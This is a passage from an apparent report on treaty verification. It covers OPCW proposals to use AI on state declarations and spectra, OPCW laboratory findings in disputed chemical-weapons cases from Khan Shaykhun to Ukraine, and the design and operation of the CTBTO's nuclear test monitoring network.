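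| Models for chemical detection | Evaluate existing ones, build where necessary | Interpret spectra and combine readings from several sensors |
| Virtual and augmented reality | Develop | Train inspectors for complex or dangerous missions |
| Automated laboratories | Monitor, and learn to evaluate | Follow how chemistry is changing |
| AI in general | Monitor continuously | Find new uses and risks |

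The first item has the strongest case because it responds to a problem the secretariat can describe exactly. Roughly 90 states submit declarations about chemical facilities and activities. Nearly a third of these states do not use a standard format, and some send printed or handwritten pages. A declaration can be in any of six languages and run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Older declarations survive as paper or poor scans. The secretariat therefore lacks the structured data it would need to look systematically for anomalies, such as an export that one state declared but its trading partner never declared as an import.

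The proposed system would convert each declaration into machine-readable text and translate it, then extract the relevant facts into a database. An expert would check every record before approving it. The system would preserve the original wording, including mistakes, because correcting a government's declaration would change the evidence. It would also log every later change. The group borrowed much of this design from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has begun using AI for similar documents on a network with no outside connection. The group advised the OPCW to start with a small pilot and to set error rates that would trigger a review.

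The advice on detection could matter more to the laboratory, but it is less certain. Reference libraries cover only a fraction of known molecules, and the usual method of identification fails when a spectrum matches nothing in the library. AI models can predict a compound's spectrum from its structure, which would let chemists compare a sample with many substances that nobody has measured. The models can also propose structures that would explain a spectrum.

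A chemist could certainly use a predicted spectrum to decide what to look for next. It might not be enough to support an accusation, because the accused state could object that the sample had been matched to a calculation, not to a real substance. The working group seems aware of this difficulty, since it wanted the designated laboratories to help validate such models against reference standards and said that any method using AI must meet the strict requirements of OPCW verification. The OPCW already tests laboratories with known samples, and this would extend the practice to software.

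The group also concluded that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but could support wider efforts to govern AI by contributing its knowledge of chemistry to certification standards.

### The skills the secretariat lacks

The OPCW's core expertise is chemistry, but many important advances in AI come from other fields. The working group therefore advised the OPCW to hire data scientists to design models, data engineers to supply the models with reliable data, and software engineers to connect them to existing systems. The group thought the secretariat needed such people even to be an informed buyer of AI tools. The IAEA's safeguards department already has dedicated specialists of this kind.

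AI specialists alone would not be enough, because a chemist is more likely to notice that a model's answer is chemically impossible. The group proposed basic AI training for everyone and advanced training for about five to ten of the secretariat's subject experts, who would help define projects and test the results. It also wanted staff to document how they built each system and why, which is sensible because most professional staff must leave after about seven years.

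The evidence for this staffing plan is uneven. The IAEA is a close comparison because it, too, handles confidential declarations from governments. But the group also relied on a McKinsey survey of businesses and a Medium blog post, which are weak evidence of whom a treaty secretariat with a tight budget can recruit or keep.

Member states have responded well to the work so far. At the Executive Council's March 2026 session, the European Union (2026) welcomed the Board and secretariat's work mapping the risks and opportunities of AI. The states still have to make the harder decisions about posts and money.

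### The AI research challenge

The OPCW had already tried paying outsiders for AI expertise, which was cheaper. In July 2024 it invited researchers in all member states to propose uses of AI in its work (OPCW, 2024). The EU and the United Kingdom would fund four winners for a year's work, at up to €65,000 each and €260,000 in all. The OPCW had held a similar competition a few years earlier to look for ways of detecting toxic chemicals from changes in plants.

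Board members and secretariat staff judged the proposals together. According to the OPCW's rules, they considered scientific merit, cost and whether the organization could realistically use the result. Applicants also had to explain how to measure their systems' performance and what training and upkeep the systems would need. These requirements were useful for a secretariat with few AI specialists, since a prototype that only its inventor can maintain would add little to its capacity.

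*Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025) reported that the winners came from the University of Alberta in Canada, the Dutch research organization TNO, South Korea's Military Academy and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. TNO and the British laboratory already analyse samples as part of the designated network, so half of the awards went to institutions whose chemical analysis the OPCW had tested.

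The TNO and British projects concerned forensics. TNO's, *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), was also meant to extract clues to a substance's origin. The British project, *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025), looked for signatures in mass spectrometry data that would help chemists compare samples. The Alberta team worked on a reference library for identifying chemicals, and the Korean team on a dataset to improve analysis and help inspectors prepare safely for field missions.

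The teams were due to deliver their final reports by the end of 2025, and the secretariat would then decide which ideas to pursue. In March 2026 the AI working group still wrote about the results in the future tense, saying they would help show how far the OPCW could trust computer-generated spectra. A month later, slides from OPCW (2026) listed using the challenge's outcomes among its future tasks.

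## How OPCW laboratory findings held up in disputed cases

An accusation of chemical warfare raises three questions: which chemical was present, whether somebody used it as a weapon, and who did so. Chemists can often answer the first from a sample alone. The second also requires witnesses, medical records and knowledge of the scene, because chemicals can leak by accident and police may legally use some that are banned in war. The third usually depends on information about aircraft, orders and suspects, and a sample may provide little of it. Governments that reject OPCW findings mostly object to an answer to the third question, but they often do so by disputing the chemistry.

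### From collection to report

The OPCW relies on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held a sample since it was collected. Where possible, inspectors take the sample themselves or watch someone else take it. In a Syrian case that OPCW (2017) described, the team sealed and photographed each sample it received. A team member kept the sample until it reached their field office, and the team checked every seal before signing the sample over to anyone else.

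Portions of the sample, with the usual blanks and controls, then go to at least two designated laboratories, which work separately. The secretariat compares their results and writes the report. A state that has asked for help with a case on its own territory receives the report and decides whether other members may see it.

| Safeguard | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Seals and signed receipts | Someone swapping or contaminating a sample on the way |
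| A portion kept by the host state | A later claim that the OPCW altered the sample |
| Blanks | Mistaking background or contamination for a finding |
| Controls | A laboratory missing a chemical that is present |
| Two laboratories | One laboratory's error or dishonesty |
| Secret laboratory names | Pressure on the chemists and their governments |

These safeguards protect a sample only from the moment it is collected. If somebody had planted sarin in the soil beforehand, the laboratories would correctly report it. The OPCW therefore ranks its evidence. In the Syrian case, the investigators counted only first-hand testimony and specimens taken in their presence as primary evidence. Samples collected by witnesses were secondary if testimony, documents or photographs supported them, and tertiary if not.

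### Sarin at Khan Shaykhun, 2017

On the morning of 4 April 2017, people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in north-western Syria, began to collapse with convulsions, pinpoint pupils and trouble breathing. About 100 died. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which was mandated to establish whether attackers in Syria had used chemicals, but not to identify the attackers.

The town was too dangerous to visit, so the team went to a neighbouring country whose hospitals had taken in casualties. The first members of the team set out within 24 hours. On 5 April they watched pathologists take specimens from three people who had died, and three days later they watched hospital staff draw blood from ten patients. Two designated laboratories found signs of sarin or a sarin-like substance in all three bodies and in seven of the ten patients. One of the patients who tested negative appeared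 to have ordinary injuries, which suggests that the tests were not detecting sarin indiscriminately.

The phrase "sarin-like" is cautious because blood tests cannot always distinguish sarin from its close relatives. Sarin loses part of its molecule when it binds to proteins in the blood, so a relative that differs only in that part leaves the same trace. The soil evidence was clearer because both laboratories found intact sarin in soil from a crater in the road. The White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, had handed over the samples from the scene on 12 and 13 April. On a rock from the same area, one laboratory found sarin and the other found only its breakdown products and by-products of its manufacture. Sarin breaks down quickly, so this difference is not surprising.

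Syrian medical organizations also supplied specimens they had taken from 14 people without the team present. Two of the names matched those of people whose blood the team had obtained under its own supervision. DNA tests confirmed that each pair of samples came from one person, and all four samples were positive. The team therefore gave more weight to the organizations' other specimens, though it set aside three people's results as inconclusive.

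The Syrian government had its own samples, which it said an unnamed volunteer had collected. The state research centre that ran Syria's chemical weapons programme and the OPCW's laboratory both found sarin in the same soil from the crater. Opposing sides had therefore supplied evidence of the same chemical, and the OPCW noted that Syria did not dispute that sarin or a similar substance had been used.

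The parties disagreed about how the sarin got there. Most witnesses described a jet attack early in the morning. Two people the government presented for interview said no aircraft had appeared until about 11:00, and one described a cloud over a "chemical warehouse". The team had recovered no part of a munition and could not explain how the sarin had spread. It still concluded that somebody had used sarin as a weapon, most likely releasing it at the crater. This conclusion is weaker than the identification of the chemical because it depends on testimony and on samples that others collected. However, sarin has almost no civilian use that could innocently explain its presence.

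The by-products in the soil later helped to answer the third question, who was responsible. In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN and OPCW body set up to assign responsibility, blamed the Syrian government, partly because impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile. The OPCW had sampled that precursor when Syria gave up its declared weapons. Russia rejected the report and in November vetoed renewal of the Mechanism's mandate.

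### Salisbury and the second chemical

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer also fell ill. Britain's Porton Down laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. The British government blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

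An OPCW team took blood from the three victims and environmental samples from the places where the Skripals had reportedly come into contact with the poison. The samples reached the OPCW's laboratory on 23 March. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), staff split them in front of a British expert, and Britain kept one portion of each. Two designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. The team also took portions of samples that the British authorities had collected, to check Britain's analysis.

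The results confirmed the British identification. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, described the chemical as very pure but gave its name only in the classified report, which was available to member states. High purity suggests a skilled maker, but it also leaves chemists with fewer impurities that might indicate how or where the agent was made.

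Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, tried to use the laboratories' own work to dispute this finding. He said that Moscow had received confidential information from Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. Citing a document dated 27 March, he said that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent that causes confusion and hallucinations, according to RFE/RL. He added that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. This implied that the poison might have come from the West. But Lavrov also acknowledged that the Swiss had found a Novichok, as the journalist Iva Tsoy noted in The Insider.

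The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the substance in question was 3Q, a precursor of BZ, which the OPCW's own laboratory had put in a control sample. Two designated laboratories had correctly reported finding it. The 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, in which the laboratories had found no chemical other than the nerve agent.

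This explanation fits the OPCW's normal use of controls. BZ would also explain the poisoning poorly. It blocks the receptors for the chemical messenger acetylcholine, whereas a Novichok disables cholinesterase, the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down. The laboratories that tested the victims' blood found evidence of the agent Britain had named.

Outsiders nevertheless had to take much of the reply on trust. The OPCW withholds the laboratories' full reports even from its member states, because the reports might reveal who wrote them. It had also refused a Russian request to name the laboratories. A Spiez spokesman said his laboratory's contract prevented it from confirming or denying Lavrov's account, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). Spiez could say only that it had no doubt about Porton Down's identification. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses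 Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical after the OPCW's explanation.

Secrecy therefore made it easy to misuse a partial leak and hard to answer it quickly, but the laboratories had reason to fear spying. On 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke, Dutch security services caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The Dutch government later said the men had planned to travel on to Spiez.

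That summer two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury, and one of them died. The OPCW found the same chemical as in Salisbury but could not establish whether it came from the same batch, because the agent in the earlier samples had been exposed to moisture and the storage conditions of the later sample were unknown.

In November 2019 the member states, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the convention's lists of chemicals. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) explains that the change took effect on 7 June 2020 and obliges states to declare and destroy the listed agents. Russia still denied any part in the Salisbury attack.

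### Alexei Navalny, 2020

The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him for two days before he was flown to the Charité hospital in Berlin. German, French and Swedish laboratories concluded that the cause was a Novichok, and Germany asked the OPCW for help on 4 September.

Germany's request limited the OPCW's team to taking samples from Navalny, and Germany gave the team no other information. On 6 September the team checked his identity and watched hospital staff take blood and urine. The OPCW's laboratory received the samples but sent them out for analysis only after Germany asked it to on 11 September. Germany thus controlled the scope of the mission and the timing of the analysis, although it did not handle the samples after collection.

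Two designated laboratories found that Navalny had been exposed to a cholinesterase inhibitor. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), traces of the inhibitor resembled those of two groups of Novichok agents on the convention's lists, but the inhibitor itself was not listed. The convention still bans its use as a weapon, because the ban covers all toxic chemicals, listed or not.

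In the Navalny case, the OPCW had to identify a substance that did not exactly match any on the treaty's lists, and its finding agreed with those of the other laboratories. Maire (2022), in *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, counted five separate tests that pointed to poisoning. The Omsk doctors had said that their own tests found no cholinesterase inhibitor, but no independent laboratory could check their samples.

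Russia's foreign ministry called the affair a planned conspiracy. Sputnik (2020) reported that the ministry suggested the two unnamed laboratories also had links to the "military-political structures of the Euro-Atlantic community". The OPCW could not refute this without naming the laboratories. Agreement from a Chinese or Iranian laboratory would have been harder to dismiss, but outsiders cannot tell whether one took part.

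In October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts to Russia as well. Fernando Arias, by then the OPCW's Director-General, said that a team could leave at short notice if the legal conditions were met and Navalny consented to the team seeing his medical file and the samples held by Russia, according to the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*. The two sides exchanged letters until March 2021, but the visit never took place.

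### Tear gas in Ukraine

The findings in Ukraine concern CS, a common tear gas. Police may use it against rioters, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare. Identifying CS is fairly easy, so the more important question is where it came from and why it was there.

The OPCW has published three sets of laboratory findings at Ukraine's request:

| Report | Where the laboratories found CS |
|---|---|
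| November 2024 | A grenade from a trench and soil beside it |
| February 2025 | All the grenades from two front-line positions, with soil and vegetation |
| June 2025 | Two grenade shells, soil, vegetation and the remains of a drone |

Two designated laboratories independently analysed the samples for the first report (OPCW, 2024). The second report (OPCW, 2025) also found CS in the places where the grenades had first lain. For the third, seven samples tested positive, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. But Ukrainians had collected the evidence before the OPCW received it, so the early chain of custody depended on their records and testimony. This makes the evidence less secure than in Salisbury, where the OPCW's own team took samples at the scene.

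Ukraine says the grenades, marked RG-Vo, come from Russian factories. The OPCW has not said who used them. The Russian state outlet Vesti reported in September 2026 that Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, questioned the experts' honesty, said their work was full of inconsistencies, and pointed out that the secretariat had named no culprit.

Ukraine then tried to fill this gap itself. In November 2026 the OPCW circulated a Ukrainian investigation of an incident on 20 September 2024 near Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), it was the first investigation to link the CS to Russia's armed forces, and its evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a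 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026) reported that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication. Analysis of the grenade, however accurate, could not settle whether the post was genuine.

Officials from 34 countries and the EU responded by asking for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Russia denies using such munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. It calls the OPCW's experts dishonest but apparently still sees value in having them confirm its own claims. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported in November 2026 that Russia regularly sends the organization data on alleged Ukrainian use, and the newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027.

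### The dissenting inspectors of Douma

The most serious challenge to the OPCW's technical judgement came from inside the organization, over its investigation in Douma, an opposition-held town near Damascus. Dozens of people died there on 7 April 2018. Two industrial gas cylinders lay at the scene, one on a roof and the other on a bed in another building. OPCW (2018) reported that the Fact-Finding Mission was in Damascus by 15 April, but security risks kept it out of Douma for almost a week. The victims had already been buried, so the team had no autopsies like those that had helped it the year before.

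Designated laboratories found various chlorinated organic compounds but no trace of a nerve agent. In March 2019 the OPCW concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that it was probably chlorine. Chlorine use is much harder to prove than sarin use because the gas disperses and many of the compounds it leaves behind can also have ordinary sources.

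Documents leaked later in 2019 showed that two inspectors disagreed. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft the interim report, complained in June 2018 that a revised draft overstated the evidence. He said the chlorinated compounds were present only in traces, which a product such as household bleach might explain, but the draft left out the concentrations. It also omitted doubts about the medical evidence. Some victims had apparently collapsed quickly and foamed heavily at the mouth, which did not seem to fit chlorine.

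The other inspector, an engineer, Ian Henderson, studied the damage to the cylinders and buildings. He judged it more likely that someone had placed the cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If so, the attack might have been staged, as Syria and Russia claimed.

Arias stood by the report. In February 2020 the OPCW published an inquiry into the leaks, which found that neither man had seen all the evidence. Whelan had left the organization before the team did most of its work, and Henderson had only a minor supporting role, although he maintained that he had been a member of the team. The OPCW said its conclusion rested on later interviews and analyses, and on three outside engineering studies that supported the finding that the cylinders fell from above. It considered Henderson's assessment a matter of attribution, which the Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to decide.

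This answered questions about the evidence better than questions about how the OPCW had handled dissent. The inquiry investigated a breach of confidentiality, not whether the objections were scientifically sound. José Bustani, the organization's first Director-General, was among those who wanted it to give the inspectors a proper hearing, but it never held the open technical discussion they had asked for.

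In January 2023, OPCW investigators gave a fuller reply on the substance. They considered whether the attack had been staged and rejected that explanation. They found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 identified people. The balance of evidence now favours that account. The laboratories' skill could not have prevented the dispute, because the inspectors disagreed mainly about how to interpret trace compounds, symptoms and bent metal, not about whether the instruments had worked.

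### The OPCW's attribution team

The 2023 investigators belonged to the Investigation and Identification Team, which the secretariat formed to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The Conference had given the secretariat this power in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Russia and other opponents argued that the convention did not allow the secretariat to take on this role.

The team uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal court. In its first three reports, it blamed Syrian government forces for attacks in Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, and in the fourth it blamed the Islamic State group for an attack in Marea. Ukraine (2026) welcomed a fifth report, on Kafr Zeita, at the Executive Council's March session. In response to the first report, the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The Council restored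 them only after the government had changed.

Outside Syria, the 2018 decision lets the secretariat give technical help to a state that is trying to identify the perpetrators of an attack on its own territory. The answer to the question of responsibility has therefore come from different bodies:

| Case | Chemical | Who assigned responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Sarin | Joint UN and OPCW body: Syrian government |
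| Salisbury, 2018 | Novichok | Britain and its allies: Russia |
| Douma, 2018 | Probably chlorine | OPCW attribution team: Syrian air force |
| Navalny, 2020 | Unlisted agent similar to Novichoks | Western governments: Russia |
| Ukraine, 2024 | CS | Ukraine: Russian troops |

In the cases other than Douma, the laboratories identified a distinctive chemical or a closely related one, and no published evidence has overturned their results. The results have not led any accused government to accept responsibility, but the laboratories' technical skill did limit what governments could plausibly deny. At Khan Shaykhun, for example, Syria could plausibly dispute the aircraft's role but not the presence of sarin.

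### An inspection nobody has requested

All these investigations relied mainly on evidence from the victims' side. Chemists could identify the poison from a Salisbury sample, but they had no sample from a suspected Russian laboratory to compare it with. The match with Syria's stockpile was possible only because Syria had earlier handed over its chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested an investigation of alleged use, the convention's formal procedure for looking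 into attacks. States had instead used improvised missions and technical assistance visits, which need only the agreement of the country that invites the experts.

The reasons are probably political. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence to choose the right site, and the accused may clear the site before inspectors arrive. Finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused, who could also demand an inspection in return.

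The secretariat nevertheless trains for such an inspection, with exercises that use live chemical agents. Many member states are less prepared. As of May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies they could use, although the convention requires both.

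## How the test-ban monitoring network was designed, built and run

The CTBTO's sensor network follows a plan that seismologists worked on for twenty years before the test-ban treaty existed. They met in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament conference set up in 1976, and tested their ideas in three worldwide trials. When diplomats began negotiating the treaty in 1994, a prototype of the network's data centre was already receiving recordings in Arlington, Virginia.

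### Why governments needed a standing group of seismologists

In September 1957 the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton explosion, code-named Rainier, deep enough under Nevada to trap all its radioactive products. Seismic waves are the only signals from such a test that reach the outside world, and earthquakes produce them too, so any ban on underground explosions would depend on telling explosions from earthquakes.

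Governments disagreed about how well anyone could detect underground nuclear tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test at distances of up to 400 kilometres, then raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) notes that the new figure was also doubtful, because it rested on a recording from Alaska that contained many other signals of similar size. In July 1958, at a conference of experts from East and West, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 control posts, which was never built. Even with this network, inspectors would have had to check some events of five kilotons or more each year, about 20 by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one.

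In 1973, after one of the experts' occasional meetings, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would achieve little. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments and a consistent agenda. Sweden took the idea to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its task was to specify the stations, communications and data centres of an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events.

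Scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part, as did some from India and Pakistan, whose governments later declined to sign the treaty. More than 50 countries participated in the group over two decades. North and Stead report in *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* that the group adopted every report, procedure and data format unanimously. Requiring unanimity must have slowed the work, but it also meant that no participating government could easily dismiss the design as the work of other countries.

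### Three worldwide tests

Under the group's first plan, stations would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. They would send the full recording, which is far larger, only when someone asked about a particular event. The plan suited the technology of the 1970s, when analysts read the measurements off the recordings by eye and sent them by telex at about 80 bits per second.

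In the first test, in 1984, participants exchanged only the short measurements, mostly over the World Meteorological Organization's telex network. The second test, which lasted six weeks in 1991, added full recordings and faster links. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington processed the data.

The second test showed that many countries could follow quite complex procedures and that email worked better than telex. But the four centres' results proved very hard to reconcile, and the experts concluded that a single centre would be better. Having several centres had presumably appealed to governments because neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis.

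Governments had long objected to exchanging live, continuous recordings, but they dropped their objections with the political changes around the end of the Cold War. The group then planned a third test, close to a full rehearsal. The August 1994 plan called for 58 primary stations, which would send data continuously, and 93 auxiliary stations. The Center for Monitoring Research in Arlington became the only data centre. Contractors of a US defence agency supplied many of its features, and visitors from more than 30 countries helped to develop, run and evaluate it.

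Full operation began on 1 January 1995. Between nine and twelve analysts worked seven days a week and published a bulletin of each day's seismic events worldwide within 48 hours of the end of that day. A database failure in May 1995 caused the loss of a week of bulletins, the only gap in five years. When snowstorms shut down Washington in January 1996, the bulletins still came out on time. In June 1996 the analysts moved to a five-day week, and some bulletins then took up to five days.

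The centre also used the test to study its own reliability. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their results differed mainly over events near the limit of what the network could detect. In a July experiment, using much more data from auxiliary stations improved the results only slightly. This supported the plan to request auxiliary recordings when needed instead of collecting them all.

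Outside users provided better evidence of quality. The US Geological Survey's earthquake centre began using Arlington's measurements in 1995 and could then assign magnitudes to many more events. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles the world's earthquake records, began finding fewer events that everyone else had missed, especially in the southern oceans. Neither organization was responsible for the test, and both could compare their results from before and after it began.

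The Arlington centre handed over to Vienna on 20 February 2000, after listing 99,212 events. More than 50 countries had taken part by running stations, sending data or lending staff. The software moved to Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. Many of the analysts and engineers trained in Arlington went on to work for the secretariat or on the member states' verification working group.

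### What the treaty took from the tests

*NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, says the negotiators relied heavily on the group's seismic work. All three worked at the institute, and Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, so they are well informed but hardly neutral. The similarities between the group's tests and the treaty's monitoring system support their account.

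| Part of the treaty's system | What the tests had tried |
|---|---|
| One data centre | Four centres in 1991, then one |
| 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations | 58 and 93 in the plan of August 1994 |
| Continuous recordings from primary stations | The same, in the third test |
| Auxiliary recordings on request | Full recordings on request, later by automatic email |
| A common data format | The group's own format |
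| States judge what caused an event | The Arlington centre published measurements but did not identify explosions |

The tests contributed much less to the rest of the network, which detects sound in the oceans and atmosphere and samples the air for radioactivity. The Arlington centre received its first ocean and atmospheric sound data in late 1995 and its first radioactivity data in 1996, the year the United Nations adopted the treaty. Its bulletins did not include atmospheric sound until December 1998. The negotiators therefore settled on 60 stations for atmospheric sound with very little experience of using such stations together.

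The negotiators compared proposed designs by how well each would detect a one-kiloton nuclear explosion anywhere on Earth, according to *CTBTO*, a chapter by the data centre's staff in a seismology manual (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012). The figure was a planning aid, and the treaty also bans smaller explosions.

### Four ways to sense an explosion

An explosion shakes the ground, the sea or the air, depending on where it happens, and a nuclear one also produces radioactive material. The network uses four technologies to detect these effects. The table gives the network's size by type of facility, with certification figures from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

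| Facilities | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 | Ground vibrations, continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 | Ground vibrations, with data sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles and, at half of them, gases |
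| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 | Samples from the radionuclide stations |

Seismic stations matter most because all nuclear explosions since 1980 have taken place underground. Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. A wave reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. Software shifts the recordings to line up the wave, then adds them together, which strengthens the wave and cancels much of the random noise. The time differences also show which direction the wave came from.

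Some of these arrays are older than the treaty. The United States paid for a large one in south-eastern Norway around 1970, because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests. Scientists at NORSAR and in the United States later developed a smaller array, which opened in 1985 and became a model for stations in other countries. In 2000 the large array became the first facility in the network to be certified. The CTBTO therefore inherited instruments and skills that governments had paid for to monitor one another's nuclear tests.

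**Hydroacoustic stations** detect underwater explosions. Eleven are enough for the whole world because a layer of the ocean traps sound and carries it far. Six stations use underwater microphones connected to the shore by cable. Most of these are at small islands and have microphones on opposite sides, since the island blocks sound. The other five stations use seismometers near the shores of steep islands, where sound from the water turns into ground vibrations. The seismometer stations are less effective but much cheaper.

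The hydroacoustic network also shows that a certified station may not be working. All 11 stations were certified at the end of 2025, but the northern cable of the one at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, needed repair, and a ship's crew had to replace a section of it. CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced in July 2026 that the repair had given the network full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

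**Infrasound stations** monitor the atmosphere for explosions by recording sound too low for people to hear. Each has at least four sensitive barometers, typically one to three kilometres apart, with pipes that reduce wind noise. The sound can travel thousands of kilometres by bouncing between the ground and layers of air about 50 and 120 kilometres up, but it takes nearly an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres. Volcanoes and meteors also produce infrasound.

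Only **radionuclide stations** can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Each station draws at least 12,000 cubic metres of air through a filter every day, and a detector measures the gamma rays from the material caught on the filter. The energies of these rays show which radioactive substances are present, including any of the 84 relevant to the treaty. The relative amounts of the substances can show whether they came from a bomb or another source, such as a nuclear power plant.

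Particles from an underground test may never escape, but gases can leak out through cracks. Forty of the stations are therefore also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that does not react with rock or wash out in rain. At the end of 2025, 32 had the necessary equipment and 26 of these systems were certified. Civilian nuclear facilities also release xenon, and the amount in the air varies greatly. The CTBTO has run mobile detectors in Japan to measure normal levels.

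Seismologists can say within hours where and when something happened, but they may have to wait weeks to learn whether it was nuclear, and may never find out. The wind must first carry radioactive material to a station. Collecting a particle sample then takes a day, letting short-lived natural radioactivity die down can take another, and measuring takes most of a third. The network's designers aimed for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion within about 14 days if it happened in the atmosphere or leaked radioactive material into it.

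The 16 laboratories check the stations' findings by remeasuring selected samples, usually more precisely. They resemble the OPCW's designated laboratories in that the secretariat certifies them, visits them for assessments and runs a proficiency test every year. However, the treaty names the 16, so another laboratory cannot join by passing the test. Only five of the 14 laboratories certified for particles were also certified for xenon.

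### How Vienna and national operators share the work

The secretariat in Vienna sets the technical requirements for a station, and national operators meet them. To be certified, a seismic station must deliver at least 98 per cent of its data, keep time to within a hundredth of a second and send nearly all its data to Vienna within five minutes. The secretariat reviews the certification after a major repair or change of equipment.

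At the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had been certified, or 307 of the planned 337 facilities. Eight more stations were complete but not yet certified, two were under construction and five were in contract talks. Work had not started on the other 13 stations, which may take a long time because construction depends on their host governments.

In March 2026, a team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks built an infrasound station at Palmer Station, a US research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. The CTBTO certified it on 5 October, which brings the certified total to 308 if nothing else has changed. The United States has now provided all the infrasound stations required of it, according to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, although it has not ratified the treaty.

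The secretariat can leave the design, transport and installation of a station to an operator, as this job shows. The university's team spent several years designing the station and arranging transport. It shipped about eight tons of equipment to the Falkland Islands, including more than three tons of batteries, and crossed from South America in a 77-foot sailing boat. The station has four sites, each with four hubs from which 24 noise-reduction lines spread out like spokes. Refuelling a generator there would be difficult, so the engineers chose solar power and batteries, which meant designing the station to run on half the power that others in the network use. They installed the station in 20 days.

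The university now runs 22 of the network's stations around the world, or about 7 per cent of the planned total. Its technical centre also monitors nuclear activity for the US government, which helps to explain why it has so many suitable engineers. The CTBTO can therefore draw on the university's expertise in keeping instruments running in the Antarctic.

Less experienced operators need more help. In 2025 the secretariat worked on more than 130 stations, in person or remotely, and its staff trained local operators whenever they visited. The secretariat also relies on host governments to let equipment through customs. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed agreements that cover such matters, and 42 of the agreements are in force. Under the treaty, hosts must pay the running costs of auxiliary stations, and some struggle to do so.

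Because the network relies on national operators, a government could try to alter recordings of its own test. Each station therefore adds a digital signature to its data, using a secret key stored in a tamper-resistant device. If anyone changes the data afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Stations also report whether the door or lid of an equipment vault is open. A government could still switch a station off, but that would draw attention, and stations in other countries would keep recording.

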